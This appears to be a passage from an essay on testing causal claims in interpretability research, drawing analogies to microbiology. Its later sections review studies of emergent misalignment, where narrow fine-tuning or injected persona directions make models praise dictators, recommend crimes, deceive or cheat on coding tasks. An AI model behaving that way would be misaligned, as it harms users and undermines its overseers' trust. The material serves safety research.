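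Some narrower questions can be answered quickly. For instance, an experimenter can put the 144 heads in any order and look for the point at which removing one more stops the behavior. They remove the first half, then remove more heads if the behavior survives or restore some if it doesn't, halving the remaining range each time. Eight tests are enough to find a head whose removal stops the behavior when the heads before it are already gone. This identifies one part that matters in one damaged model. A different order may identify a different part, and comparing several orders is a quick way to look for redundancy.

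A claim of necessity should state how extensive the search was. "Ablating this head stopped the behavior" and "no pair of heads outside the circuit restored it" can both be checked. The extent of the search matters even more for a claim that a part is *not* involved, because in the OR case, where either of two parts is enough to produce the behavior, ablating only one has no effect.

### Bacteria with spare genes

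Microbiologists met the same problem with Falkow's test, which a growing number of genes fail even though they matter in disease. Ghosh and O'Connor (2017), in *Beyond Paralogs*, review the evidence from *Legionella pneumophila*, which causes Legionnaires' disease. The bacterium releases more than 300 proteins into the cells it infects, and losing any one of them rarely affects its growth there.

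The SidE family of four genes shows the OR pattern clearly. The bacterium can lose any one of the four and still grow inside its host. When researchers deleted all four, it grew poorly in two species of amoeba, and putting back SdeA alone restored its growth. The same design is useful for experiments on networks, because restoring one part after a joint ablation shows whether that part is enough by itself.

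Ghosh and O'Connor distinguish five kinds of redundancy. Two proteins may do the same thing to the same target, or act on it in different ways. They may also affect different steps of one pathway, different pathways that serve one process, or different processes that serve one goal. The backup name movers that copied names before the ablation resemble the first kind. Two routes to "Rome" that share no parts would resemble redundant pathways, which are harder to find because their parts may look nothing alike.

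Similarity can also make components look redundant when they aren't. The *Legionella* protein VipD has three relatives with the same active region, but VipD works by attaching to a particular host protein, and at least two of the relatives don't attach to it. Two attention heads with similar attention patterns might likewise write different information, so only a joint ablation can show that one compensates for the loss of the other.

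Even deleting redundant genes together may not reveal their role. Three *Legionella* genes, the Lgt family, each code for a protein that blocks protein production in the host cell. Deleting all three doesn't impair the bacterium's growth. Deleting them along with two other genes that have the same effect only partly restores the host's protein production, which suggests that further genes are involved. Ghosh and O'Connor add that some genes may seem dispensable only because laboratory infections leave out conditions the bacterium meets in nature. Similarly, if a researcher ablates five heads and still sees the behavior, a sixth head may also be producing it, or the test prompts may leave out those on which the five heads matter.

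## Putting the mechanism into a model that lacks it

If a behavior survives every ablation tried, an experimenter can still add the suspected mechanism to a model that lacks the behavior and check whether the behavior appears. Redundancy is less of a problem in this test because a backup mechanism cannot hide the effect of an addition.

Casadevall and colleagues argue that removal alone can never settle a causal claim in biology, because the investigator would have to rule out every hidden variable that might explain the loss. Addition avoids this problem. Some immune cells carry a receptor that binds antibodies, and when researchers inserted its genes into cells that lacked it, those cells began to engulf targets marked by antibodies. Cancer researchers narrowed down a cause by first making normal cells tumorigenic with DNA from cancer cells, then getting the same result with a single cloned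 gene.

Adding a mechanism to a network is valuable even though hidden mutations are not a concern there, because many kinds of damage can stop a behavior but few can start one. For example, damage is very unlikely to make a model answer "Rome" whenever the prompt contains "marigold" and answer correctly otherwise. The argument is weaker for simple behaviors, such as repeating one word or declining to answer, because other disturbances to the model may also produce them.

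### Three experiments that share a name

Researchers use "sufficient" for the results of three different experiments.

| Experiment | Starting point | What a success shows | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration, or complementation | A run of the affected model M with several parts ablated | The restored part is enough to bring the behavior back | Everything in M that the experimenter did not ablate |
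| Patching | A run of M on a prompt that does not produce the behavior | The copied values can decide the output on that prompt | All of M's weights, including whatever fine-tuning built |
| Inoculation | The naive model M0 | The addition can produce the behavior in M0 | Whatever M0 already contains |

A part can pass patching but fail inoculation. In one version of the marigold model, the trigger detector and the "Rome" promoter work only as a pair. Copying the detector's output from a prompt with "marigold" into a run without it produces "Rome", because the promoter is already in the model's weights. Adding the detector alone to M0 does not change the answer, because M0 has no promoter. The patch is evidence that the detector controls the answer in the fine-tuned model, but not that the detector is all that fine-tuning added.

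Researchers can meet the draft sufficiency criterion by putting the mechanism into either a naive model or a run that lacked the behavior, so anyone who relies on the criterion should specify which experiment supports their claim.

### A patch that works through an unused pathway

Even a successful patch can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch can produce the expected output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. The problem arises when the experimenter patches along one direction instead of copying all of a part's values. If h is the activation vector in the run they are changing and h′ the vector in the run they are copying from, patching along a unit vector v gives

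h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has one input x, three hidden numbers and one output y:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The network copies its input to its output through h₃. The number h₁ changes with the input but does not affect the output. The number h₂ could change the output, but it is always 0. Running the network on x = 1 gives h = (1, 0, 1), and running it on x = 5 gives h′ = (5, 0, 5). Patching from the second run into the first along h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected.

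Suppose the experimenter instead patches along v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), which lies halfway between h₁ and h₂:

1. The extent along v is 0.71 in the run on 1 and 3.54 in the run on 5, a difference of 2.83.
2. Multiplying v by 2.83 gives (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding this to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

This patch looks just as successful as the one along h₃, but it leaves h₃ at its old value of 1. Patching along v takes the difference between the two runs in h₁, which has no effect on the output, and turns it into a change in h₂, which never changes in normal use. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone leaves the output at 1.

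Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the indirect-object task. The feed-forward block of layer 8 contributes little to this task. It sits between the heads that signal the position of the repeated name and the name movers that use this signal. The block computes 3,072 hidden activations and then compresses them into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations cannot affect its output.

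They trained a direction in these hidden activations so that patching along it would push the model toward the wrong name. On new sentences, the patch cut the logit difference between the two names by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the block's output, the patch cut the difference by only 13.5%. Copying all of the block's hidden activations instead raised the difference by about 8%, in favor of the right name.

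A direction trained on the residual stream did much better on the corresponding checks. It cut the difference by 141%, so the model scored the wrong name higher on average. Removing the part of the direction that the name movers do not read still gave a cut of 128%, and copying the whole residual stream gave 124%. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching in the residual stream because everything that earlier layers add at a position has to pass through it.

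I think their most persuasive result is that they could still find an effective direction in the feed-forward block after replacing its weights with random ones. A patch that works in a block with random weights cannot be evidence of what the block learned.

The problem extends to weight edits. One fact-editing method adds a rank-one matrix to the output weights of a feed-forward block, for example to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues showed that in many layers of GPT-2 XL, such an edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction and depends heavily on the part of that direction that cannot affect the block's output. So an edit can succeed in a block that never stored the fact.

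### The reply, and what remains of the objection

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard the supposed illusions as facts about how networks spread information over many numbers. Several of them had developed *distributed alignment search*, the method Makelov and colleagues used to train their directions.

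They first argue that the test for an illusion would also classify the correct answer as one. In the three-number network, raising h₃ by 2 while lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so even the h₃ direction, (0, 0, 1), has a component that cannot affect the output. Removing that component leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

This counterexample works only if the vector is not rescaled to length one, which the patching formula requires and which Makelov and colleagues did. With the rescaled vector (0, 0.89, 0.45), the patch gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the h₃ direction passes the test. But the misleading direction v passes too, because the network has only one output and the useful part of every direction lies along (0, 2, 1). So this three-number network can illustrate how a misleading patch works, but it can't be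 used to check whether the test detects one. The test can distinguish between directions in GPT-2's feed-forward block because the block has 768 outputs.

Wu and colleagues also consider the patch in the feed-forward block a failure to find anything, because it changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. They add that a fall in one name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would halve the logit difference without changing the answer. That is true, but cutting GPT-2's usual logit difference on these sentences by 46.7% lowers the odds from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. The patch had a substantial effect, though usually not enough to change the answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that a few such components together would change it.

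Their criticism of another experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. A direction that only has to turn one answer into another may not work for any other fact. Training on many facts and testing on new ones would exclude such directions.

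The two groups also disagree about which parts of a network are real units. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the hidden numbers of the small network would make v look like the true route and h₃ look like a mixture. They call v misleading in GPT-2 because they treat feed-forward blocks and attention heads as meaningful units. That assumption is reasonable, but anyone whose claim depends on it should state it.

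Neither paper could establish how often patches succeed for the wrong reason, because nobody knew the right reason independently. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by planting hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' normal answers did not change. Liu and Chen could then switch them off and see which patches stopped working.

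Trained directions relied heavily on the planted pathways. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", the kinds of pathway that visibly pushed neurons out of their normal range supplied more than half of the effect in 81% to 100% of the successful patches. Training rewards any direction that produces the right output, so it will use such a pathway if it finds one.

The results in ordinary models were less worrying. To look for pathways they hadn't planted, Liu and Chen held each later neuron within the range it had on normal prompts with the same answer, and checked whether the patch still worked. In GPT-2 and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons outside that range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen barred the search from using the direction that normally carries the information. These patches were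 in the residual stream, so patching there doesn't eliminate the risk. The check is unreliable when every neuron stays within its own range and only the combination is unusual, so the low figures don't prove that such patches are rare.

A narrower version of the objection therefore still holds. A successful patch along a *trained* direction shows that the direction can control the output, but the experimenter needs other evidence that the model normally uses it. The objection applies less to copying a whole component's activations, because nobody optimized that patch to succeed.

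### Grafting a few thousand weights

Inoculating a naive model can mean changing its weights. An early example is Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, who worked mainly with RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019. They fine-tuned it on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review, then copied a small number of the fine-tuned weights into the original model:

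grafted weight = original weight + γ × (fine-tuned weight − original weight)

Here γ is 1 for the weights they copied and 0 for the rest. They chose which weights to copy by starting with those that had changed most during fine-tuning and then adjusting the selection to improve performance on the task.

Copying at most 0.01% of the fine-tuned model's weights (fewer than 8,500) into the original model recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's score on every task with the larger training sets. Copying equally few weights worked much worse when they were chosen at random or because they had changed most during fine-tuning. The resulting model also gave the same answers as the fine-tuned model on at least 86% of test items in every task, which is better evidence than a similar total score.

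However, a grafted model that reaches 95% of the fine-tuned model's score can have a sufficiency share below 0.95, because the naive model may already do fairly well. On a task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question, the fine-tuned model scored 88.0% and the grafted model 84.7%, or 96% of the full score. If the naive model scores 50% by guessing between the two possible answers, the graft supplied 34.7 of the 38 points that fine-tuning added, a share of 0.91, which is still impressive for so few weights.

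The search for which weights to copy is also a form of training, since it adjusts the selection until the model can perform the task, so part of the skill could come from the selection. Running the same search on a model fine-tuned for an unrelated task can test this. If copying that model's weights works nearly as well, the original fine-tuning was not the source of the skill.

The result also depended on the training method, which was stochastic gradient descent. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned with AdamW, a widely used alternative, they found no small set of weights that worked well unless they also penalized the total change in the weights. A behavior can be concentrated in a few thousand weights after one training run and spread over many more after another, even if both models behave alike, so a failed graft may only mean that the experimenter copied too few weights.

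### Steering a base model to reason

More recent experiments add directions to activations instead of copying weights. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, studied models that developers had trained to work through problems at length before answering. Their naive models were the *base models* from which this training started. The experiment had three stages:

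1. They trained a small sparse autoencoder on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. This gave 5 to 15 categories of reasoning step, such as checking a result.
2. For each category, they trained a vector to add to the base model's activations. The vector had to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token at places where the two models disagreed.
3. The base model then solved new problems. Whenever the two models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined the category, and the program added the matching vector to the base model.

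The sufficiency share is the fraction of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models that steering closed. For example, one 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5% on grade-school math problems. Steering raised this to 95.5%, compared with the reasoning model's 97.2%, for a share of 0.94. On a harder set of problems, the share for the same pair was 0.60.

The results depended strongly on the reasoning model's training. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts, steering closed about 76% of the gap on average. For four models trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11%, though the twelve results in their table average about 8%. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while imitation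 teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that their method may simply have failed to find good vectors for the imitation-trained models.

For the models trained by reinforcement learning, the program steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens. But the base model received more help than this figure suggests, because the reasoning model ran alongside it throughout. Each disagreement between the two models marked a place where the base model was about to depart from what a better model would write, and that information alone could help it avoid mistakes.

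Venhoff and colleagues removed one ingredient at a time to see what each contributed. They did this for two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, where the full method closed about 77% of the gap.

| Change to the method | Gap closed, 1.5 billion parameters or 32 billion |
|---|---|
| Random vectors of equal size | −28% or −13% |
| The wrong category of vector | 20% to 28% |
| Steering at random positions | −8% or 28% |

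The choice of vector matters, since random vectors made both models perform worse than they did without steering. The timing of the steering also matters, and it came from the reasoning model. The experiment is good evidence that a few directions can induce useful reasoning steps in the base model, but it doesn't show that the directions alone turn a base model into a reasoning model. To show that, the experimenter would have to replace the live reasoning model with a timing rule that the base model can compute itself.

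### Dose and random directions

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that some published experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. They examined three common kinds of intervention and found that all three moved activations away from those that occur in normal runs. Christopher Potts, a co-author, had also co-written the reply to Makelov and colleagues.

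Grant and colleagues don't conclude that the interventions are invalid, because an unusual activation is harmless if what is unusual about it doesn't affect later layers. It is harmful if it activates a pathway that normal inputs don't, but whether that matters depends on the claim. Someone who only wants to control the model may not care which pathway the direction uses.

Testing a range of doses shows whether the direction's natural strength is enough to produce the behavior. Suppose a direction in the marigold model reaches 6 to 10 on prompts with the trigger and stays below 1 on other prompts. The experimenter could raise it in M0 to 4, 8, 16 and 80 and record the share of "Rome" answers at each dose. If the answers appear at 8, the fine-tuned model reaches that dose by itself. If they appear only at 80, the direction can force the answer, but something else probably produces it in normal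 use.

A patch can set a normal value along the chosen direction and still produce an activation that never occurs in normal runs. In the three-number network, the misleading patch raised the extent along v from 0.71 to 3.54, its value in the normal run on 5. But h₂ was 2 after the patch, and it is 0 in every normal run, so a check on v alone would miss the problem. Grant and colleagues show that abnormal combinations of values are hard to avoid. If normal activations fill a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but taking one coordinate from each can give (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

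Measuring how far the patched activations lie from normal ones does not solve this either. Liu and Chen tried it on the "he" or "she" task, and two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying the patches that worked through planted pathways. Those patches tended to lie closer to normal activations than the others. Examining what later layers do with the patched activations is more informative, and Liu and Chen did this by holding neurons within their normal range.

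The standard control for dose is to add a random direction of the same size. If the behavior appears just as often, the model is reacting to the size of the addition rather than to the chosen direction. But this is a weak control, because a random direction barely overlaps with any particular feature, so almost any meaningful direction will have a larger effect. A stricter control adds a direction that the model uses for something else. For the marigold model, this could be a direction for another city or another flower. Venhoff and colleagues used wrong-category vectors in this way, and these closed 20% to 28% of the gap, while random vectors closed none. Roughly a third of the full method's benefit therefore did not depend on choosing the right category.

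### A switch or the whole cause

A naive model may already contain most of the mechanism, so even a sufficiency share of 1 can come from adding only what triggers the rest. In the marigold example, the added direction may be the one that M0 already uses for the Colosseum, and fine-tuning may have added only a connection from "marigold" to that direction.

Panigrahi and colleagues' experiments show how much the host can contribute. A few thousand fine-tuned weights were enough to produce the skill when the original model supplied all the others. When they instead kept 90% of the fine-tuned weights and set the rest to zero, the model had none of the skill without retraining.

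A host can also have the right direction and still not respond to it. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a vector for *backtracking*, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. The vector taken from the base model's activations made the reasoning model backtrack about as well as one taken from the reasoning model itself. Neither vector made the base model backtrack, even though it already had the representation, so the relevant difference between the two models probably lies in what later layers do with the direction.

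This is the problem of the susceptible host again, and the experimenter should judge M0's susceptibility before adding the mechanism. One simple method is to prompt M0 to answer "Rome" to every landmark question. If it complies, it already has the machinery to produce the answers, and a successful addition probably just switches that machinery on. If it does not comply, it may lack the machinery or may only have failed to follow the instruction, so a failed addition remains ambiguous.

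Ablation can then identify what the added direction relies on. Suppose a late feed-forward block in M0 raises the probability of "Rome" whenever the city's direction is active. If ablating this block stops the added direction from producing "Rome", while M0 still answers questions about other cities, the block is part of the mechanism even though the experimenter didn't add it. The claim should name both the block and the direction, as in "in a model that contains this block, adding this direction produces 'Rome'."

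## Testing whether a mechanism transfers

An experimenter who has added a mechanism to one naive model still has to test the transfer criterion. They can move the mechanism itself, for example by adding the same direction to another fine-tune, much as one would inoculate another species with the same culture. Or they can search again in the new setting and test whatever they find, which is like looking for a related microbe in that species. A successful search shows that both models contain the same kind of mechanism, but one model's version may still do nothing in the other.

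| Distance | What an experimenter can do | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Another prompt, same model | Move the activations | The part carries something other than its label suggests |
| Another fine-tune of the same base | Move the direction, head output or adapter | The other training data produced the behavior by another route |
| Another training seed | Move it between fine-tunes of one base, or search again after a new pretraining run | The mechanism depends on chance events in training |
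| Another size | Search again, or translate the direction with a fitted map | The translation failed, or the other model works differently |
| Another model family | The same, with different training data as well | Any of these |

A *training seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

A direction generally has no meaning outside the pretraining run that produced it. If every vector in a model's residual stream is rotated by Q and all the weights are adjusted to match, the model gives the same outputs, apart from some details of rescaling, but direction v becomes Qv. Adding the old v to the rotated model would have no predictable effect. Two models pretrained from different random weights can differ in this way, so a direction's failure to transfer between them is hardly evidence against a causal claim. Fine-tunes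 of one base model mostly keep its coordinates, so a failed transfer between them is more informative.

A mechanism that fails to transfer may still be real but specific to its original host. Marshall could not infect piglets with *Helicobacter pylori*, but he was right that it causes disease in humans. A failed transfer counts against a claim if the claim implies that the transfer should work in that host, and if the same method can transfer another, well-understood mechanism into it. Without that positive control, the failure may be due to the method.

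### Moving a computation to another prompt

The nearest test is a different prompt in the same model, and mechanisms can fail even there. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral. The prompts covered five families of computation: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates, and clock times. Each family included opposed operations, such as addition and subtraction. The procedure had four steps:

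1. Zero-ablate each head and select up to five whose loss damages one family more than the others.
2. Check whether a simple classifier can read the family or operation from the heads' outputs.
3. Ablate the heads, then restore their normal outputs only at the prompt's tokens or only at the answer's tokens.
4. Copy the heads' outputs from a prompt that asks for one operation into a prompt that asks for the opposite one.

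Many claims about what a head does rest on ablation, decoding and restoration alone. This evidence can mislead, as clock arithmetic in Qwen shows. Quirke measured damage as the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer, in nats. Ablating the five selected heads caused 1.875 nats of damage on clock problems, which divides the probability by 6.5, and at most 0.486 nats on the control families. For the most important head alone, restoring its output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired only 6%. For all five heads together, restoring their outputs at the prompt's tokens repaired 72%.

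These results might suggest that the leading head determines whether the model adds or subtracts. To test this, Quirke copied the head's output from an addition prompt, such as "What time is it 3 hours after 2:00?", into a matching subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209 nats, which more than triples its probability. But when both prompts used the same operation, the log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.338 nats. If the head determined the operation, the patch between different operations should have had the larger effect. Impossible answers also became more likely. The patch seems to have carried general information about the source prompt, and without the same-operation control, its effect would have looked like a successful transfer.

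The other heads and sets of heads that passed the prompt-restoration test also failed to transfer cleanly. Restoring one Mistral head at the prompt's tokens repaired essentially all of its damage on date problems, but moving its output to another prompt changed the source answer by only 0.001 nats. Decoding was particularly weak evidence, because randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the families at least as well as the selected heads.

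Quirke also checked whether the method could detect a mechanism that does transfer. A *function vector* is an average of activations from worked examples of a task. Adding one to a Qwen prompt that didn't state the task raised the success rate from 27% to 80%. But the same vector never overrode an explicit instruction to do the opposite, and the head experiments required that kind of override. The method can supply missing information but may be unable to contradict information already present, so the failed patches don't show that the heads carry no such state.

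A second check used small transformers trained to add and subtract modulo 10, with three training seeds. All three models learned the task perfectly, but only one developed a compact state that could switch the operation. Intervening on that state produced the other operation's answer up to 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. Models with perfect scores on the same task can therefore differ in whether they have a mechanism that an experimenter can manipulate.

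The full transfer test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and family, with 25 problems per family, and many of the head results lack confidence intervals. The study did not test whether feed-forward blocks or groups of components outside the selected sets carry the operation. But the answer wouldn't change Quirke's main conclusion that a head can be necessary, readable and repairable without carrying the computation its label names. Anyone who says that a head "selects addition" therefore needs a transfer test with controls.

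### Emergent misalignment as a test case

*Emergent misalignment* occurs when training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that neither secure code nor the same kind of insecure code framed as educational had this effect. Turner and colleagues then produced model organisms by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. Many later studies use their data or models.

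The measure of this behavior is less stable than the percentage of "Rome" answers. A language model usually grades each answer for alignment and coherence on scales from 0 to 100. Studies commonly count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, but some require more coherence or use another rubric. The rate also depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a list of 48. Rates are therefore comparable only within a study.

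A single rate can also hide differences in what the models do. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with similar overall rates can have markedly different profiles of bad behavior, and that common measures can register a loss of ability as a change in behavior. This matters for causal claims, as it did for the streptococcus theory of polio.

### Finding the candidate mechanism

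In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. (This is a different Wang from the author of the indirect-object study.) They ranked the 2.1 million features of a sparse autoencoder by how much their activation rose, then steered with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest responded to speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others responded to sarcasm.

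The rise in the toxic-persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned fine-tunes from the aligned ones in the main comparison. But the feature also rose in models that scored 0% on the misalignment test, including one trained to cheat on coding tasks and some whose training data contained only 5% bad examples. These models resemble healthy carriers, but they may also be early cases, since models trained on a larger share of bad examples did become misaligned, and the one trained to cheat showed more deception on other tests.

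Soligo and colleagues used a simpler method. They averaged the activations on misaligned answers and subtracted the average on aligned answers:

v = mean(activations on misaligned answers) − mean(activations on aligned answers)

Directions found this way for different fine-tunes were very similar, with cosines mostly above 0.8. But misaligned and aligned answers also differ in content and style, so v may partly represent those differences.

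Nadaf reduced this problem by examining Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same response after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and after one that described the speaker as cautious, so the difference in activations reflected the description. Repeating this gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four topics. These subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, where 1 means identical and random subspaces would score about 0.0008.

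The naive model therefore already contained the candidate mechanism. As with the healthy carriers of cholera, this is only weak evidence against it.

### Removing it and adding it

Researchers have removed several kinds of candidate mechanism. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on the medical, financial and sports data. In each fine-tuned model, they replaced the outputs of the five most important heads with those of the original model. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) ablated directions in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 after fine-tuning it on bad medical advice.

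| Study | What the experimenters removed | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf | Persona subspace, throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% → 0.0% | Random subspace: 27.5% |
| Nadaf | Persona subspace, after fine-tuning | Down by 36% of the original rate | Random subspace: up by 1.6% |
| Haseeb and Tahir | Five heads, medical fine-tune | 38.9% → 22.9% | Random heads: 33.5% |
| Haseeb and Tahir | Five heads, financial fine-tune | 50.7% → 12.5% | Random heads: 55.3% |
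| Li and colleagues | The model's own direction | 4.48% → 1.30% | Direction from a code fine-tune: 15.28% |

Nadaf's two results support different claims. Removing the subspace during training prevented the behavior from forming, but removing it from a finished model gave a necessity share of only 0.36 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.52). Either the finished model also produces the behavior through other routes, or ablation at that stage is too weak to stop it.

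The result during training has another possible explanation. With the subspace removed, the model's score for learning the intended bad advice fell from 0.902 to 0. Perhaps the model could no longer represent a bad adviser at all, so the removal prevented it from learning the narrow behavior as well as from generalizing it. The score came from the same alignment grades as the main result, so the two findings aren't independent. Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

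Steering against the direction during training can increase the behavior it was meant to prevent. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, steered a Qwen2.5 model away from its persona direction while fine-tuning all its weights on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%, while steering along random directions left the rate at or below its usual level. The result held across three training seeds. The paper attributes the increase to training compensating for the steering, which pushes the activations' component along the persona direction past zero, whereas projection only sets that component to zero.

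Adding the candidate gives clearer results. When Nadaf injected the subspace into the untouched model at increasing doses, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. A random vector of equal size produced none. The fine-tuned model's rate was 27.7%, so the sufficiency share was 0.71 at the second-highest dose and 1.64 at the highest. At least 98% of the responses were still coherent, but that doesn't show that the fine-tuned model reaches such doses in normal use.

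The added mechanism may not produce quite the same behavior. Wang and colleagues found that steering GPT-4o with the toxic-persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. No single feature matched the profile of any fine-tuned model. So the toxic-persona feature can produce misalignment, but probably not the full pattern that fine-tuning produces.

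Fine-tuning also lowers the activation of some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes an "assistant persona" feature whose activation fell more than any other's in the misaligned models. Raising it re-aligned the models more strongly than steering with any other feature and brought their misalignment score below 1%. An account that includes only the toxic persona therefore leaves out at least one part of the change.

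Knowing the subspace also did not help Nadaf identify which weights to change. Preventing the weights from updating along it during fine-tuning barely changed the share of misaligned answers, which was 26.6% with the restriction and 26.7% without it. Editing the weights after fine-tuning to stop them from writing into the subspace also failed. The behavior came back at the same injected dose as before the edit, and about 97% of the newly measured direction lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear.

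### Other fine-tunes of the same base

Finding that several fine-tunes use the same parts is weaker evidence that a mechanism transfers than moving a part from one fine-tune to another. Haseeb and Tahir did both. In each of their three fine-tunes, they ranked 368 heads by how far copying a head's output into the original model moved that model toward the fine-tune's misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five in all three fine-tunes. Three random lists of five would share even one head only about once in a thousand tries.

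However, the lists were not independent, because all three fine-tunes started from the same weights. Some heads may write strongly to that layer regardless of the training data. Replacing the five medical heads in a fine-tune on *good* medical advice hardly changed its preference for misaligned answers. A further check would be to rank the heads in that benign fine-tune and see whether the same three rank highest.

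They then moved the three shared heads' outputs from one fine-tune to another and compared the effect with that of the recipient's own heads:

recovery = (score with donor's heads − score with original model's heads) / (score with own heads − score with original model's heads)

Across the six pairings, average recovery ranged from 0.59 to 1.19, where 1 means the donor's heads worked as well as the recipient's own. This is direct evidence of transfer between fine-tunes. But the score measured the model's preference between two prewritten answers, not what it would write itself, and the test used only nine prompts. The medical fine-tune wrote all the answers, which might favor some pairings over others.

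Nadaf compared how fine-tuning on medical, financial and sports advice shifted the activations of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The shifts had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. Chance alone would give 0.014, but random adapters on the same base model already resemble each other more than that, so they are the better comparison.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from models fine-tuned on less similar data. In Olmo, Li and colleagues found a cosine of 0.77 between the medical and financial directions, but −0.04 between the medical and insecure-code directions. As the table shows, ablating the insecure-code direction in the medical fine-tune more than tripled that model's misalignment.

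Li and colleagues suggest that the format of the data matters more than its topic. In a Qwen model, the direction from bad medical advice had a cosine of 0.80 with the direction from a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Both datasets consist of ordinary conversation. When the researchers rewrote the medical advice as code, its direction had a cosine of only 0.46 with the original direction. Rewriting the unpopular tastes as code gave a cosine of −0.12 with the medical direction.

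These findings don't contradict the successful transfers. Nadaf compared three fine-tunes on harmful advice, and Haseeb and Tahir used the same three kinds of data. All three belong to the group that Li and colleagues also found to be similar. So there is decent evidence that advice fine-tunes share a direction, but not that a single direction underlies all emergent misalignment.

The rise in misalignment after the failed transfer needs its own explanation. The two directions are nearly at right angles, so projecting out the code direction removes at most about 1% of the medical direction's readout. The ablation must have removed something else, perhaps something that suppressed the behavior. Ablating random directions at the same layer would show whether the model is fragile there.

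Code and advice fine-tunes may also share a feature even though their average directions differ. The toxic-persona feature rose in GPT-4o fine-tunes of both kinds, and negative steering reduced misalignment in both. A sparse autoencoder may separate this shared feature from differences in format, but a difference between averages does not.

### Other seeds, sizes and families

Training seeds have received less attention. Nadaf's main prevention result and Drake and Eberstadt's reversal each covered three fine-tuning seeds, while Haseeb and Tahir ran each of their fine-tunes once. All of these studies started from released base models, so they can't show whether a new pretraining run would produce the same mechanism.

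Drake and Eberstadt came closest to testing whether a mechanism transfers by moving a persona direction between two Qwen2.5 models that shared only their pretraining. The recipient gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is real but small, and because of the shared pretraining, the experiment provides little evidence about models with unrelated coordinates.

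Whether a model uses the mechanism can also depend on the training method. When Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code using a low-rank adapter, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned and its activations moved toward the persona direction. When they trained all the weights on the same data, 0.3% of the answers were misaligned and the activations moved away from that direction. A direction could therefore be the cause of misalignment in the model with the adapter even if it failed to transfer to the other model.

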